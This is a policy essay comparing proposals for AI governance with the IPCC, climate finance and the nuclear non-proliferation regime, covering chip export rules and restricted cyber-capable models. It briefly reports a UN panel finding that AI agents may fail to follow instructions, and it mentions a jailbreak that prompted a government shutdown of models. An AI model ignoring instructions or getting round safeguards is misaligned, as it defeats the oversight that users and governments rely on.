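By June the negotiators were working from a different design. A United Nations (2025) draft already set the panel at 40 independent experts, its size today, and another United Nations (2025) draft from that month added "balanced geographic representation". Resolution 79/325 kept both in August. Under it, the Secretary-General proposes the members and the UN General Assembly appoints them.

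| | IPCC | G77 request | UN Scientific Panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenary | Governments | Governments | None |
| Who elects the leaders | Governments | Governments | The 40 experts |
| Who approves the summary | Governments, line by line | Not specified | The 40 experts |
| Main output | A full assessment every five to eight years | Annual reports and quarterly digests | An annual report and occasional briefs |
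| New research | None | Could commission studies | None |

Kenya negotiated on behalf of the G77 for eight months. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, the group joined the consensus and said it had shown "considerable flexibility", but it still wanted the new bodies to continue "under a strong intergovernmental framework".

The group did better on membership than on structure. Seventeen of the 40 members are nationals of G77 countries and two more are Chinese, so they hold almost half the seats. Eight members are African. But nationality is an imperfect guide to which countries' problems a researcher knows best. The Senegalese member works at Princeton, the Nigerian one at a Canadian university and the Iranian one at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh.

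### Speed, independence and ownership

The new panel has worked quickly. Its members first met on 3 March 2026, and the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) came out on 1 July, after more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. The IPCC's last full assessment took from 2015 to 2023. One study in the preliminary report found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate it would double between 13 and 24 times in eight years, so an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

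The IPCC is slow mainly because it drafts thousands of pages and puts them through several rounds of review, not because of line-by-line approval. Approval takes about a week, after some weeks for written comments. An AI panel could probably have had both an annual report and a government plenary, as the G77 wanted, if it published each report two or three months later. The quarterly digests would have been harder. Approving four digests and an annual report at five days each would have taken delegates 25 days a year, and small missions in New York could not have kept up.

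Haste also delayed the panel's first full report. In its *FAQ* on the panel, the United Nations had promised an inaugural annual report for July, but only a preliminary one arrived. The United Nations (2026) now expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The text of the preliminary report shows the gain in independence more clearly. It warns that concentrating AI in a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", and names the United States and China as the countries whose companies build nearly all the leading general-purpose models. It also says there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. In an IPCC-style session, either country could have delayed the warning about concentration for days. No government could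 do so here, because under the UN's rules the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval".

Governments still have considerable control over the panel. They nominate candidates, although people could also apply directly, and they can question the co-chairs in the General Assembly up to twice a year. They excluded military AI from the panel's work from the start. The panel has to work within existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and in 2027 the Assembly may decide whether it continues. A panel that offended enough governments could lose its mandate even if none of them had edited its reports.

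The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre, a think tank that developing countries set up in Geneva. The United States and Paraguay voted against. The Inquirer reported that the US delegate said her country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments may influence. She also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres in effect answered that complaint in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, which says three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

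The current panel presents its findings to governments that took no part in writing them. Katowice suggests that an IPCC-style plenary might not have won the Americans over, and it could even have given a hostile government a veto over every line. But it would have obliged other governments, including many with no AI experts of their own, to send someone to read the evidence and argue about it.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) offers a third model, between the other two. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each named a representative to its advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed to the report and kept full control of its content, and governments could comment on it but not block it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so the UN could easily adopt this arrangement, which would give the G77 part of what it asked for.

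The refusal to let the panel commission research may matter more to developing countries than its lack of a plenary. The preliminary report lists the global AI supply chain, from mining to data labelling, among the subjects that need further investigation, and finds no standard way to measure AI's environmental impact over its full life cycle. Campaigners who say the South has borne the burden of AI through its labour and minerals need this evidence, but the panel cannot produce it because it is restricted to existing research.

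### The technology centre

The climate convention's Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) helps countries use technology. Negotiators agreed to create it in Cancún in 2010, and it began taking requests a few years later. A developing country sends a request through a national office it has named. A small staff in Copenhagen defines the task and finds a firm, university or institute to carry it out from a network of several hundred members. The country pays nothing, and the CTCN usually spends no more than $250,000 on a request. The CTCN pays for advice, such as a feasibility study or a draft efficiency standard for refrigerators, but the country has to find money for the equipment.

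The CTCN has had roughly $10 million a year, mostly from voluntary contributions, and the parties to the convention have repeatedly expressed concern about its funding. If it spent all of that on requests costing the full $250,000 each, it could handle 40 a year, or about one every four years for each of the roughly 150 developing countries. In practice, many requests cost less, and the centre has worked in more than 100 countries. Its results are hard to judge because even a good feasibility study achieves little unless someone then funds the project.

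UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, proposed an "AI-focused centre and network" on this model in its *Technology and Innovation Report 2025*. It would give developing countries technical assistance, help them build skills and arrange technology transfer, perhaps by building on existing bodies such as an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices. UNCTAD described the proposal in two paragraphs and did not estimate its cost. It also proposed a separate shared computing facility, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, for countries that cannot afford their own machines.

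A CTCN-sized grant might go further in AI than in climate policy, because it can pay for useful software but not for a power station. The United Nations panel describes machine translation for Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. In one case, "intravenous antibiotics" was translated as "intravenous insecticides". A team with $250,000 could collect medical texts, adapt an open-weight model and test it with local doctors.

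If the team spent everything on renting advanced chips at $2.50 an hour, it would get 100,000 chip-hours. At about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, that comes to

100,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.4 × 10^23 operations.

This is roughly as much computing power as India's existing language models took to train, and one seven-hundredth of California's threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model. An AI centre could therefore provide generous amounts of computing power without helping anyone build a dangerous model from scratch.

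South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) goes further, saying that technology transfer in AI "should be mandated", together with technical assistance. A centre like the CTCN has no power to mandate transfer. It can explain to a health ministry how to use a technology, but private companies own most of what the ministry would want, and no clause in the climate convention obliges a company to hand over a patent. In AI, some companies have voluntarily released open-weight models, which are more valuable than a patent licence. They let developers in the South start from a system that was very expensive for someone else to train, and the UN panel cites crop forecasting and medical imaging among the uses. This access depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models, and it conflicts with the safety case for restricting the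 strongest ones.

No AI equivalent of the Climate Technology Centre and Network (CTCN) exists yet. The closest are two outcomes of the February 2026 AI summit in New Delhi, whose declaration had 92 signatories by March. The South Centre describes them as a platform for copying AI projects that have worked elsewhere and a shared collection of safety tools and benchmarks. Both are useful, but a ministry that is unsure what to ask for also needs people who will respond to its request. Governments want this kind of help. IT-Online reported that organisers of the Geneva Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions, and that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first.

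### What counted towards $100 billion

Developed countries promised in Copenhagen in December 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. The money could come from public or private sources, and the promise was collective, so no country had a share of its own. The OECD, whose members include most of the donors, did the counting. It found $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. In 2022 the total reached $115.9 billion, two years late:

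41.0 (direct government aid and loans) + 50.6 (development banks and climate funds) + 2.4 (export credits) + 21.9 (private money) = 115.9.

About 69 per cent of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counts towards the goal at face value. A ten-year loan of $100 million at 2 per cent interest therefore counts as $100 million. If the market rate is 5 per cent, the borrower saves $3 million a year in interest, which is worth about $23 million today, and must still repay the $100 million. Oxfam, the aid charity, adjusted for loan terms and for projects that were only partly about climate, and put the real value for 2022 at no more than $35 billion.

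The two sides had argued about this for years. In 2015 the OECD estimated that climate finance had averaged $57 billion a year in 2013 and 2014. India's finance ministry replied that the only credible figure was $2.2 billion, the amount that special climate funds had paid out. The figures differed because governments had agreed on a total without first agreeing on what to count. The climate convention required the money to be "new and additional" but did not define the baseline it should be added to.

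In Baku in November 2024, governments set a successor goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead". They also called on everyone to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. India's delegate called the deal an optical illusion. Getting from $115.9 billion in 2022 to $300 billion in 2035 requires growth of about 7.6 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. The new rules make the target easier to reach because all of development banks' climate lending can count, including the part backed by developing countries' own capital.

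### A $3 billion fund for AI

In July 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres published a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, which the G77 pointed to in Geneva a year later. Its main proposal is a Global Fund for AI. According to the South Centre, the fund is meant to give every country "a minimum irreducible AI capacity" in skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres put the fund's target at $3 billion. The idea came from his advisory body on AI, which proposed in 2024 that the fund accept money and in-kind contributions from both governments and companies.

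The South Centre still described the fund as "proposed" at the time of the Geneva meeting in July, and nobody appears to have announced a pledge to it by early October. The voluntary money that did arrive went to the science panel, whose members 117 countries had voted to appoint. It came from only four donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic fund.

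The $3 billion target is modest. UNCTAD reports that industry worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI in 2021, so the target is less than 1 per cent of that year's spending. In 2014, governments first pledged $10.3 billion to the Green Climate Fund, the convention's largest fund. That is more than three times the target, so the climate record does not suggest that $3 billion is out of reach.

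The Green Climate Fund's record suggests that a fund built on voluntary pledges could lose a large part of its money after an election. The United States pledged $3 billion to the fund in 2014 and had paid $1 billion when President Trump stopped the payments in 2017. President Biden paid another $1 billion and pledged $3 billion more, and in 2025 the second Trump administration cancelled the $4 billion still unpaid. Because the pledges were voluntary, no court or committee could make the United States pay. Funding has been much steadier for the ozone fund, whose donors pay shares based on the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget.

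Climate donors had a treaty duty to provide finance, and in 2014 they wanted developing countries to accept duties at the Paris conference the following year. An AI fund would have no treaty behind it, and nobody is asking developing countries for anything that donors would pay for. This could change if governments began negotiating safety rules that would work only if every country with a large data centre joined. Donors might then pay for inspectors even in countries where they would never have paid for chips.

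Contributions in kind would bring back the dispute over counting that followed Copenhagen. A cloud company might give computing time with a list price of $100 million that costs it $40 million to supply, and the recipient might use only half before the offer expired. The fund could truthfully report several different amounts, from $20 million to $100 million. Its founders could avoid much of this dispute by agreeing on a counting rule before anyone pledges. For example, they could count only the computing time that countries have used, valued at the supplier's cost.

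Divided equally among the G77's 134 members, $3 billion comes to about $22 million each. At $45,000 per advanced chip, including servers and networking, each country could buy about 500. Those chips could train a model the size of India's existing ones in about six days, but a training run of 10^26 operations would take nearly 16 years. Five hundred chips is a reasonable minimum for universities and hospitals, but buying them would leave nothing for electricity or staff. The chips would also need replacing after perhaps five years, when a solar farm built with climate money would still have twenty years of use left. Voluntary donors like to fund new facilities and are usually less willing to cover running costs such as electricity.

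### Does private investment change the answer?

Private money plays a much larger part in AI than it has in climate finance. Of the $115.9 billion in climate finance in 2022, only $21.9 billion was private, although many donors had hoped companies would provide most of it. In AI, companies have invested without waiting for governments. Google's $15 billion project in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam is alone five times the size of the proposed fund.

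Private investment in data centres makes the fund almost irrelevant as a source of computing power for India, Brazil, Malaysia or the Gulf states. It does much less for a country with an unreliable power grid and few paying customers. Private climate finance followed the same pattern, with very little of it reaching the poorest countries. The head of the ITU said in July that 2.2 billion people are still offline. Companies have little reason to build AI data centres for them. Where companies do build, they own the machines and sell the output at market prices, mostly to the highest-paying customers, who may live on another continent. The UN panel warns that access to AI tools does not bring equal benefit without spending on data, skills and institutions, but investors rarely pay for things like a regulator or a Tigrinya dictionary.

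Private investment could also distort how progress toward any future target is measured. If governments had promised to "mobilise" $3 billion for AI in developing countries from all sources, as they did with the $100 billion for climate, donors could try to count the private investment in Visakhapatnam and say they had met the goal five times over. The OECD tried to prevent this in climate finance by counting only private money that public money had helped to bring in, but deciding which investments would have happened anyway involves a lot of guesswork.

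A host government can get more computing power by bargaining directly with private investors than from the voluntary UN fund. If it required the owner of a one-gigawatt data centre to reserve 1 per cent of its capacity for local universities and public services, they would get 10 megawatts. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would run some 7,000 chips, or 14 times what an average country could buy with its share of the fund. The owner might demand cheaper land or power in exchange. Countries where no company wants to build have nothing to bargain with and would depend on the fund.

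## Would countries accept limits on AI in return for access to it?

Most developing countries would probably accept limits on frontier AI in return for access to it, because they have no prospect of building such models and so would give up very little. Countries that might build their own, such as India, would be much harder to persuade. India has seen suppliers tighten the rules of nuclear trade, and in June 2026 it saw the US government force two AI models offline in a single evening. An offer of access is also less attractive because anyone can download fairly good models for free.

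Under the access half of the NPT, a state renounces nuclear weapons, lets inspectors check that it has kept its word, and receives help with peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement would need a counterpart to each step, and most of the distrust concerns the last.

### India and the nuclear exchange

India called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1965 but refused to sign the one offered in 1968. It had wanted a treaty that treated all countries alike. It was also worried about China, which had fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb in 1964. Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) describes how Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sought international guarantees of India's security and found none. Singh, a senior adviser to a later prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote the essay to defend India's five nuclear tests of May 1998.

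The plutonium for India's first nuclear test, in 1974, came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. India called the explosion peaceful. It had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty, and Singh insists that it did not violate any other agreement either. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

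Other suppliers also concluded that civilian nuclear aid can help a country build a bomb. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes two responses that began in 1974. One was a "trigger list" of items that exporters would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The other was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries that first met in London and agreed on voluntary guidelines for sensitive sales. The founders, industrial countries from both sides of the Cold War, asked one another to show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, even to NPT members that had accepted every inspection. Many of those NPT members thought Article IV had promised them "the fullest possible exchange", and they had no vote in the group.

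India also lost supplies it had already contracted for. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide fuel for the Tarapur power station near Mumbai for thirty years. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, and applied the condition to existing agreements. American shipments soon ended, and France took over as supplier in the early 1980s.

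However, Singh barely mentions reactor fuel. His phrase "nuclear apartheid" refers to "differentiated standards of national security". By his account, nuclear weapons, either a region's own or an ally's, protected every region except Africa and southern Asia. He also complains that nuclear powers faced no penalty for helping others build a bomb, and accuses China of helping Pakistan. His grievance is therefore more about protection and selective enforcement than about trade. Not all of the excluded countries shared it, since African states had agreed in 1996 to make their continent a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

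In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main rule, that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India promised to separate its civilian and military facilities, put the civilian ones under inspection and continue its halt on testing. It could then buy reactors and uranium while keeping its weapons and staying outside the NPT. After 34 years of restrictions, India had most of the access that other states had obtained by renouncing nuclear weapons.

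Pakistan, which has never received such an exemption, told a UN committee in October 2025 that "discriminatory waivers and selective safeguards" were weakening the regime, according to Associated Press of Pakistan's *Non-proliferation regime undermined by discriminatory waivers amid growing nuclear dangers*. A government considering an AI agreement could conclude from the waiver that a large enough country may do better by refusing and waiting.

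The nuclear exchange did help limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Bunk reports that after India's test the CIA thought ten more countries had the potential and the incentive to build them. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to do so, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal. Supplier controls were not the only reason, because the United States and the Soviet Union also pressed their allies not to build nuclear weapons, and the United States offered some of them protection. Still, a government that thinks the exchange is unfair can be safer because of it.

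### Who may buy advanced chips

In January 2025 the Biden administration sorted the world into three groups for the sale of advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, these were 19 low-risk destinations, 25 under embargo (most notably China), and a middle group of everyone else. Most countries in the middle group could each import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, not counting small orders and sales to approved companies. A government could double its limit to 100,000 by bringing its export controls and technology security into line with American policy.

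That last offer was an exchange of restraint for supply, much like the NPT's. The limits were also looser than they sound. At the rate used for earlier examples, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, a country with 50,000 chips could reach California's threshold for a frontier model in

10^26 ÷ (50,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 5 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 58 days. The rule did not ask India to renounce frontier AI, but it would have kept India well behind the United States. No African or Latin American country was in the top group. Wealth was not the test, though, because Switzerland and Poland were in the middle group with India and Brazil.

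The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, told its staff not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the bureau said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", an objection that an Indian or Brazilian diplomat could have made.

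No single rule replaced the 2025 rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* noted that the government had still not formally repealed it after changing the China rules in January 2026. Under that change, officials would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case, in an arrangement tied to a 25 per cent tariff. This gave China, which was in the embargoed group, a route to chips that the 2025 rule would have closed.

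Officials then considered licensing by quantity. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that a draft rule would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world. According to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai that relies on press leaks, the draft sorted purchases into tiers by computing power, starting with small orders. Under that design, universities in Nairobi and Munich would have faced similar treatment for similar orders, which is fairer than licensing by country, but both would have needed permission from Washington. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026.

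Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) reported in November that American curbs now also affected Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst, said that these countries had acted as transshipment networks, meaning that goods passed through them on the way elsewhere. Malaysia had tried to prevent this. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring a permit for anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips. The curbs still affected Malaysia, even though it had enforced the supplier's rule at its own expense.

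Developing countries have mostly objected to technology restrictions in general terms. Eight months before the 2025 rule, Pakistan's deputy ambassador told an informal Security Council meeting that the Global South would fall further behind unless governments removed "all undue restrictions", according to *Pakistan Advocates for Equitable Access to Scientific Knowledge and Technology* (Pakistan's Mission to the UN, 2024). The G77 was milder in May 2026, saying only that measures restricting technology flows needed careful examination.

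Some governments have joined a group led by the supplier instead of protesting. Pax Silica, launched in December 2025 and led by the US, coordinates supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. India joined in February 2026, and Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica and Panama followed in June. These governments seem to think it is worth aligning with Washington to secure supply, even though no treaty specifies what they will get.

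### Restricted models

Chips take months to deliver and then belong to the buyer, but a developer can cut off access to a model on its own servers at any time, as India found out in the summer of 2026.

That April, the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company refused to release it to the public. It gave about 40 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. None was Indian, according to Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, and the Indian government began negotiating for "equitable" access. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said the model would create a big cybersecurity challenge for India.

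Her point makes access to AI quite different from access to nuclear energy. A country without the best tool for finding software flaws is easier to hack once somebody else has that tool, while lacking a power reactor doesn't make a country easier to bomb. India's position is closer to Singh's complaint about unequal protection than to the complaint about reactor fuel. The first users included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, whose repairs protect anyone who installs the updates, but they were unlikely to repair the custom software of an Indian bank or power grid.

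Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to India and other countries in early June. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own staff. Anthropic could not practically sort users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

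The government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique was limited and that other public models offered similar abilities. A sudden order may still be defensible if officials believe a dangerous tool has escaped control, since a month's notice would also give attackers a month to use it. But whatever the reason, a hospital or bank that had built the model into its systems would have lost it that evening.

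India's IT secretary, S. Krishnan, discussed access to AI with American officials in late June. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), by the news agency ANI, reports that he wanted reliable long-term access before India put models like Claude into its digital infrastructure. Another ANI report, *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026), quotes him as saying, "We can't have abrupt cut-offs." According to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, the Americans assured him that they would not cut off access once they had granted it. Krishnan added that India would have to see how this worked in practice. His American counterpart, Jacob Helberg, said publicly only that the release of Anthropic's models would be gradual and measured.

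Two days after that meeting, Washington let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 organisations. Financial Express' *US allows Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for 'trusted partners'* notes that nobody had published the full list. Fable 5 returned to India on 1 July. Krishnan was still negotiating for Mythos in mid-July, which suggests that Indian agencies had not yet got much use of it from the June invitation.

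India worked on alternatives while seeking access to Mythos. Its computer emergency team set up a "war room" to test software with other models, which offered an estimated 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), a report by the agency IANS. Financial Express' *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* reports that the IT ministry sped up work on Indian frontier models, and that Indian companies were considering the Chinese open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Qwen. A lawyer told the paper that India should ask for "allied-tier treatment" or at least transparent rules for trusted partners. That would move India to a better tier but keep the tiers in place, much as the 2008 waiver did. Deccan Herald's *Autonomy Imperative* also linked the cut-off to what suppliers denied India after its 1974 test.

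OpenAI has staged its releases similarly. IANS's *OpenAI limits new GPT-5.6 models for select partners over US govt request* (2026) reported in June that the company would offer its new models to trusted partners first. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, went first to testers in a security programme called Daybreak on 3 September, and a more restricted version was to follow for paying ChatGPT users. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 astra model with cyber guardrails* reports that OpenAI withheld the most advanced cyber abilities from both versions and planned to subsidise access to Daybreak for utilities, local governments and financial institutions.

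OpenAI sorted Astra's users by purpose and trust, while the June order had sorted Anthropic's users by nationality. Under OpenAI's criteria, a water company in Lima could at least argue that it resembles one in Ohio. *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, covers company executives, calls for global coordination and an investigation in Alabama, but includes no reaction from a developing country.

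### Who would give what

The closest AI counterpart to the nuclear exchange is "Chips for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, proposes that the United States and its democratic allies form the core of a group that most other states could join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Their leverage over outsiders would come from chips, because the United States and its allies, by O'Keefe's account, hold over 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain.

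Members could still pursue frontier AI, but each would have to make sure that any frontier system developed or used on its territory met common safety standards. The United States would have the same obligation. On paper, this is much more equal than Article II of the NPT, which bars most states from having the nuclear weapons that five others keep. In practice, the leading companies would already be rich when the standards took effect, while a latecomer would have to meet them before it had earned anything.

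To check compliance, governments would monitor the companies that rent out the most computing power. Experts from a central organisation would inspect members' regulation, and members would also assess one another. Influential states would also use their own intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy. This last method would mostly let influential states check weaker ones, since the United States can investigate a data centre in Malaysia far more easily than Malaysia can investigate one in Texas. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and models.

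The countries that gain most from AI would have to fund benefits for the others, especially members in the Global South. O'Keefe lists cheap access to models, help adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants recipients to take the lead in deciding what is offered. He concedes that some in the Global South think the IAEA's benefit programmes have fallen short.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes much more restraint. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs, ban research that leads towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything), and track AI chips to check how their owners use them. The leading countries would give up the most. Developing countries would keep the useful AI that exists today, so they would mainly gain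 safety.

| Arrangement | What a developing country gives up | What others check | What it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Nuclear weapons | All its nuclear material | Peaceful nuclear technology from willing suppliers |
| US chip rule of January 2025, higher limit | Some control over its own export policy | Chip imports and technology security | Up to 100,000 advanced chips |
| O'Keefe | Frontier AI without safety rules | National regulation and large computing providers | Models, computing capacity, training or cash |
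| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Training above a set size | Where chips are and what they do | Continued access to current AI |

Benefit sharing means giving other countries access to AI systems, computing power or the income from them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) suggests that leading states could share benefits only with countries that follow safety rules. The form of the benefit would then determine who is at risk if the deal breaks down.

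Suppose a state receives 10,000 advanced chips and then gives three months' notice of withdrawal, as Article X of the NPT would allow. In those 90 days the chips could perform

10,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations,

nearly a third of California's threshold, and afterwards the state would still have the chips. Access to a model on the supplier's servers has the opposite weakness. The supplier can end it at once, so the recipient bears nearly all the risk. Cash falls somewhere in between, since nobody can take back what a country has already spent on schools.

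Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable. They add that suppliers could use conditions to keep the country dependent, for example by forbidding it to build competing models or use another company's cloud. They point to technology transfers under the Kyoto Protocol's clean development mechanism, many of which came with restrictive intellectual property clauses.

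Such a deal could improve or worsen safety. A country assured of access might stop trying to build its own frontier AI, but shared technology might also bring it close enough to the leaders to make racing them attractive. Rivals do sometimes share technology that protects them both. The United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions, although a collision warning is much harder to misuse than a frontier model.

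*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines income sharing, technology transfer and controls on dangerous capabilities, and sets out what developing countries need to have in place first. Someone would have to judge whether a country was ready, and if the suppliers did so alone, they could recreate the middle tier under another name.

Competition between suppliers gives developing countries some bargaining power. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that rivalry between the United States and China strongly affects where AI's benefits go. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group even during the Cold War, but no such group for AI includes both the United States and China. A state expelled from Chips for Peace might therefore buy from China instead.

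### Chips compared with uranium

Inspectors can measure how much of a uranium sample is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The share is about 0.7 per cent in natural uranium. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb usually needs about 90. If inspectors find uranium enriched to 90 per cent in a plant declared to make reactor fuel, they know something is wrong. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form may be enough for a bomb.

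AI chips have no property like uranium's enrichment level that would help inspectors tell harmless uses from dangerous ones. The same chip can train a crop-disease model and a model for attacking power grids on the same day, and inspectors would find no physical trace of either. O'Keefe, who compares chips to highly enriched uranium, admits that chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than uranium does.

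A centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, may be a better comparison for chips. A centrifuge plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how long it runs and how its operators arrange the machines. By the time they have fuel for a power station, they have done about two thirds of the work needed for a bomb. Governments have argued for decades over whether Article IV includes a right to enrich. Any agreement on chips would begin with the same argument and involve far more countries, since hardly any country needs its own enrichment plant but nearly every country wants computing power.

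Chips are easier to control at the source than uranium, which more than a dozen countries mine. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. This advantage may not last, because China is trying to build its own chip industry.

*Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a conference paper that rejects the NPT as a model, says that developers can do fairly sophisticated training on chips nearly a decade old. This is true of small models but much less true of frontier ones. Nvidia's V100 chip, from 2017, can perform perhaps 5 × 10^13 useful operations per second. Ten thousand of them would need over six years for 10^26 operations, compared with about nine and a half months for the same number of H100s. The paper is more persuasive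 on politics when it argues that much of the South had no real voice in the NPT negotiations, whereas African countries now supply minerals that the chip industry needs and can't be ignored.

Finished models are harder to control than chips or uranium because anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them without limit. Inspectors also cannot easily sort models into peaceful and dangerous ones, because the same output can serve either purpose. India wants Mythos to list the flaws in its critical software so that engineers can repair them, but an attacker would want the same list to exploit them.

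Checking for peaceful use would therefore mean monitoring the users. A company that hosts a model can read requests and block suspicious ones, which amounts to continuous inspection. But an Indian agency would then be showing an American company the weak points of India's power grid. Under the NPT, inspectors work for the IAEA, not for the country that sold the reactor. An AI agreement might need a similar separation, perhaps with the model running on Indian servers monitored by an international body. Nobody yet knows how well such a body could stop the host country from copying the model.

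### When joining would be worth it

An invented example helps to show how much depends on trust. Suppose a state gives each part of the exchange a value in arbitrary units. It joins if

p × access + q × safety ≥ forgone value + inspection cost,

where p is the chance that suppliers keep their promise of access, and q is the chance that the agreement delivers the promised safety. Forgone value is what the state could have gained from the AI it agrees not to build. Let access be worth 10, safety 6, forgone value 8 and inspection 1, so that the total cost of joining is 9.

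| Case | p | q | Extra access | Expected gain | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both promises are credible | 0.9 | 0.8 | 10 | 9 + 4.8 = 13.8 | Yes |
| Neither promise is credible | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10 | 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 | No |
| Only the promise of safety is credible | 0.4 | 0.8 | 10 | 4 + 4.8 = 8.8 | No |
| Both are credible, but open-weight models already supply 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 3 | 2.7 + 4.8 = 7.5 | No |

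The offer is the same in the first three rows. In the third, doubt about access alone makes the state refuse, though by a narrow margin. If an event like the order of June 2026 lowered a government's estimate of p from 0.9 to 0.4, that government would move from the first row to the third.

If q is 0.8, the state needs p to be at least 0.42, assuming that a broken promise only deprives it of the benefit. If it has rebuilt its hospitals and tax offices around the model, and losing access would do it 5 units of harm, p must be at least 0.61. A state that expects to depend heavily on AI should therefore want stronger guarantees than one that plans to experiment with it.

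The last row is the hardest for suppliers to change. Open-weight models already give the state 7 of the 10 units, so the agreement adds only 3. Even if suppliers were certain to keep both promises, the state would gain 3 + 6 = 9, exactly what it gives up by joining. India estimates that other models offer 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, which is close to the invented figure of 7 in 10. But the remaining capabilities could be worth more than their share, because the flaws that only Mythos can find may be the ones that matter most.

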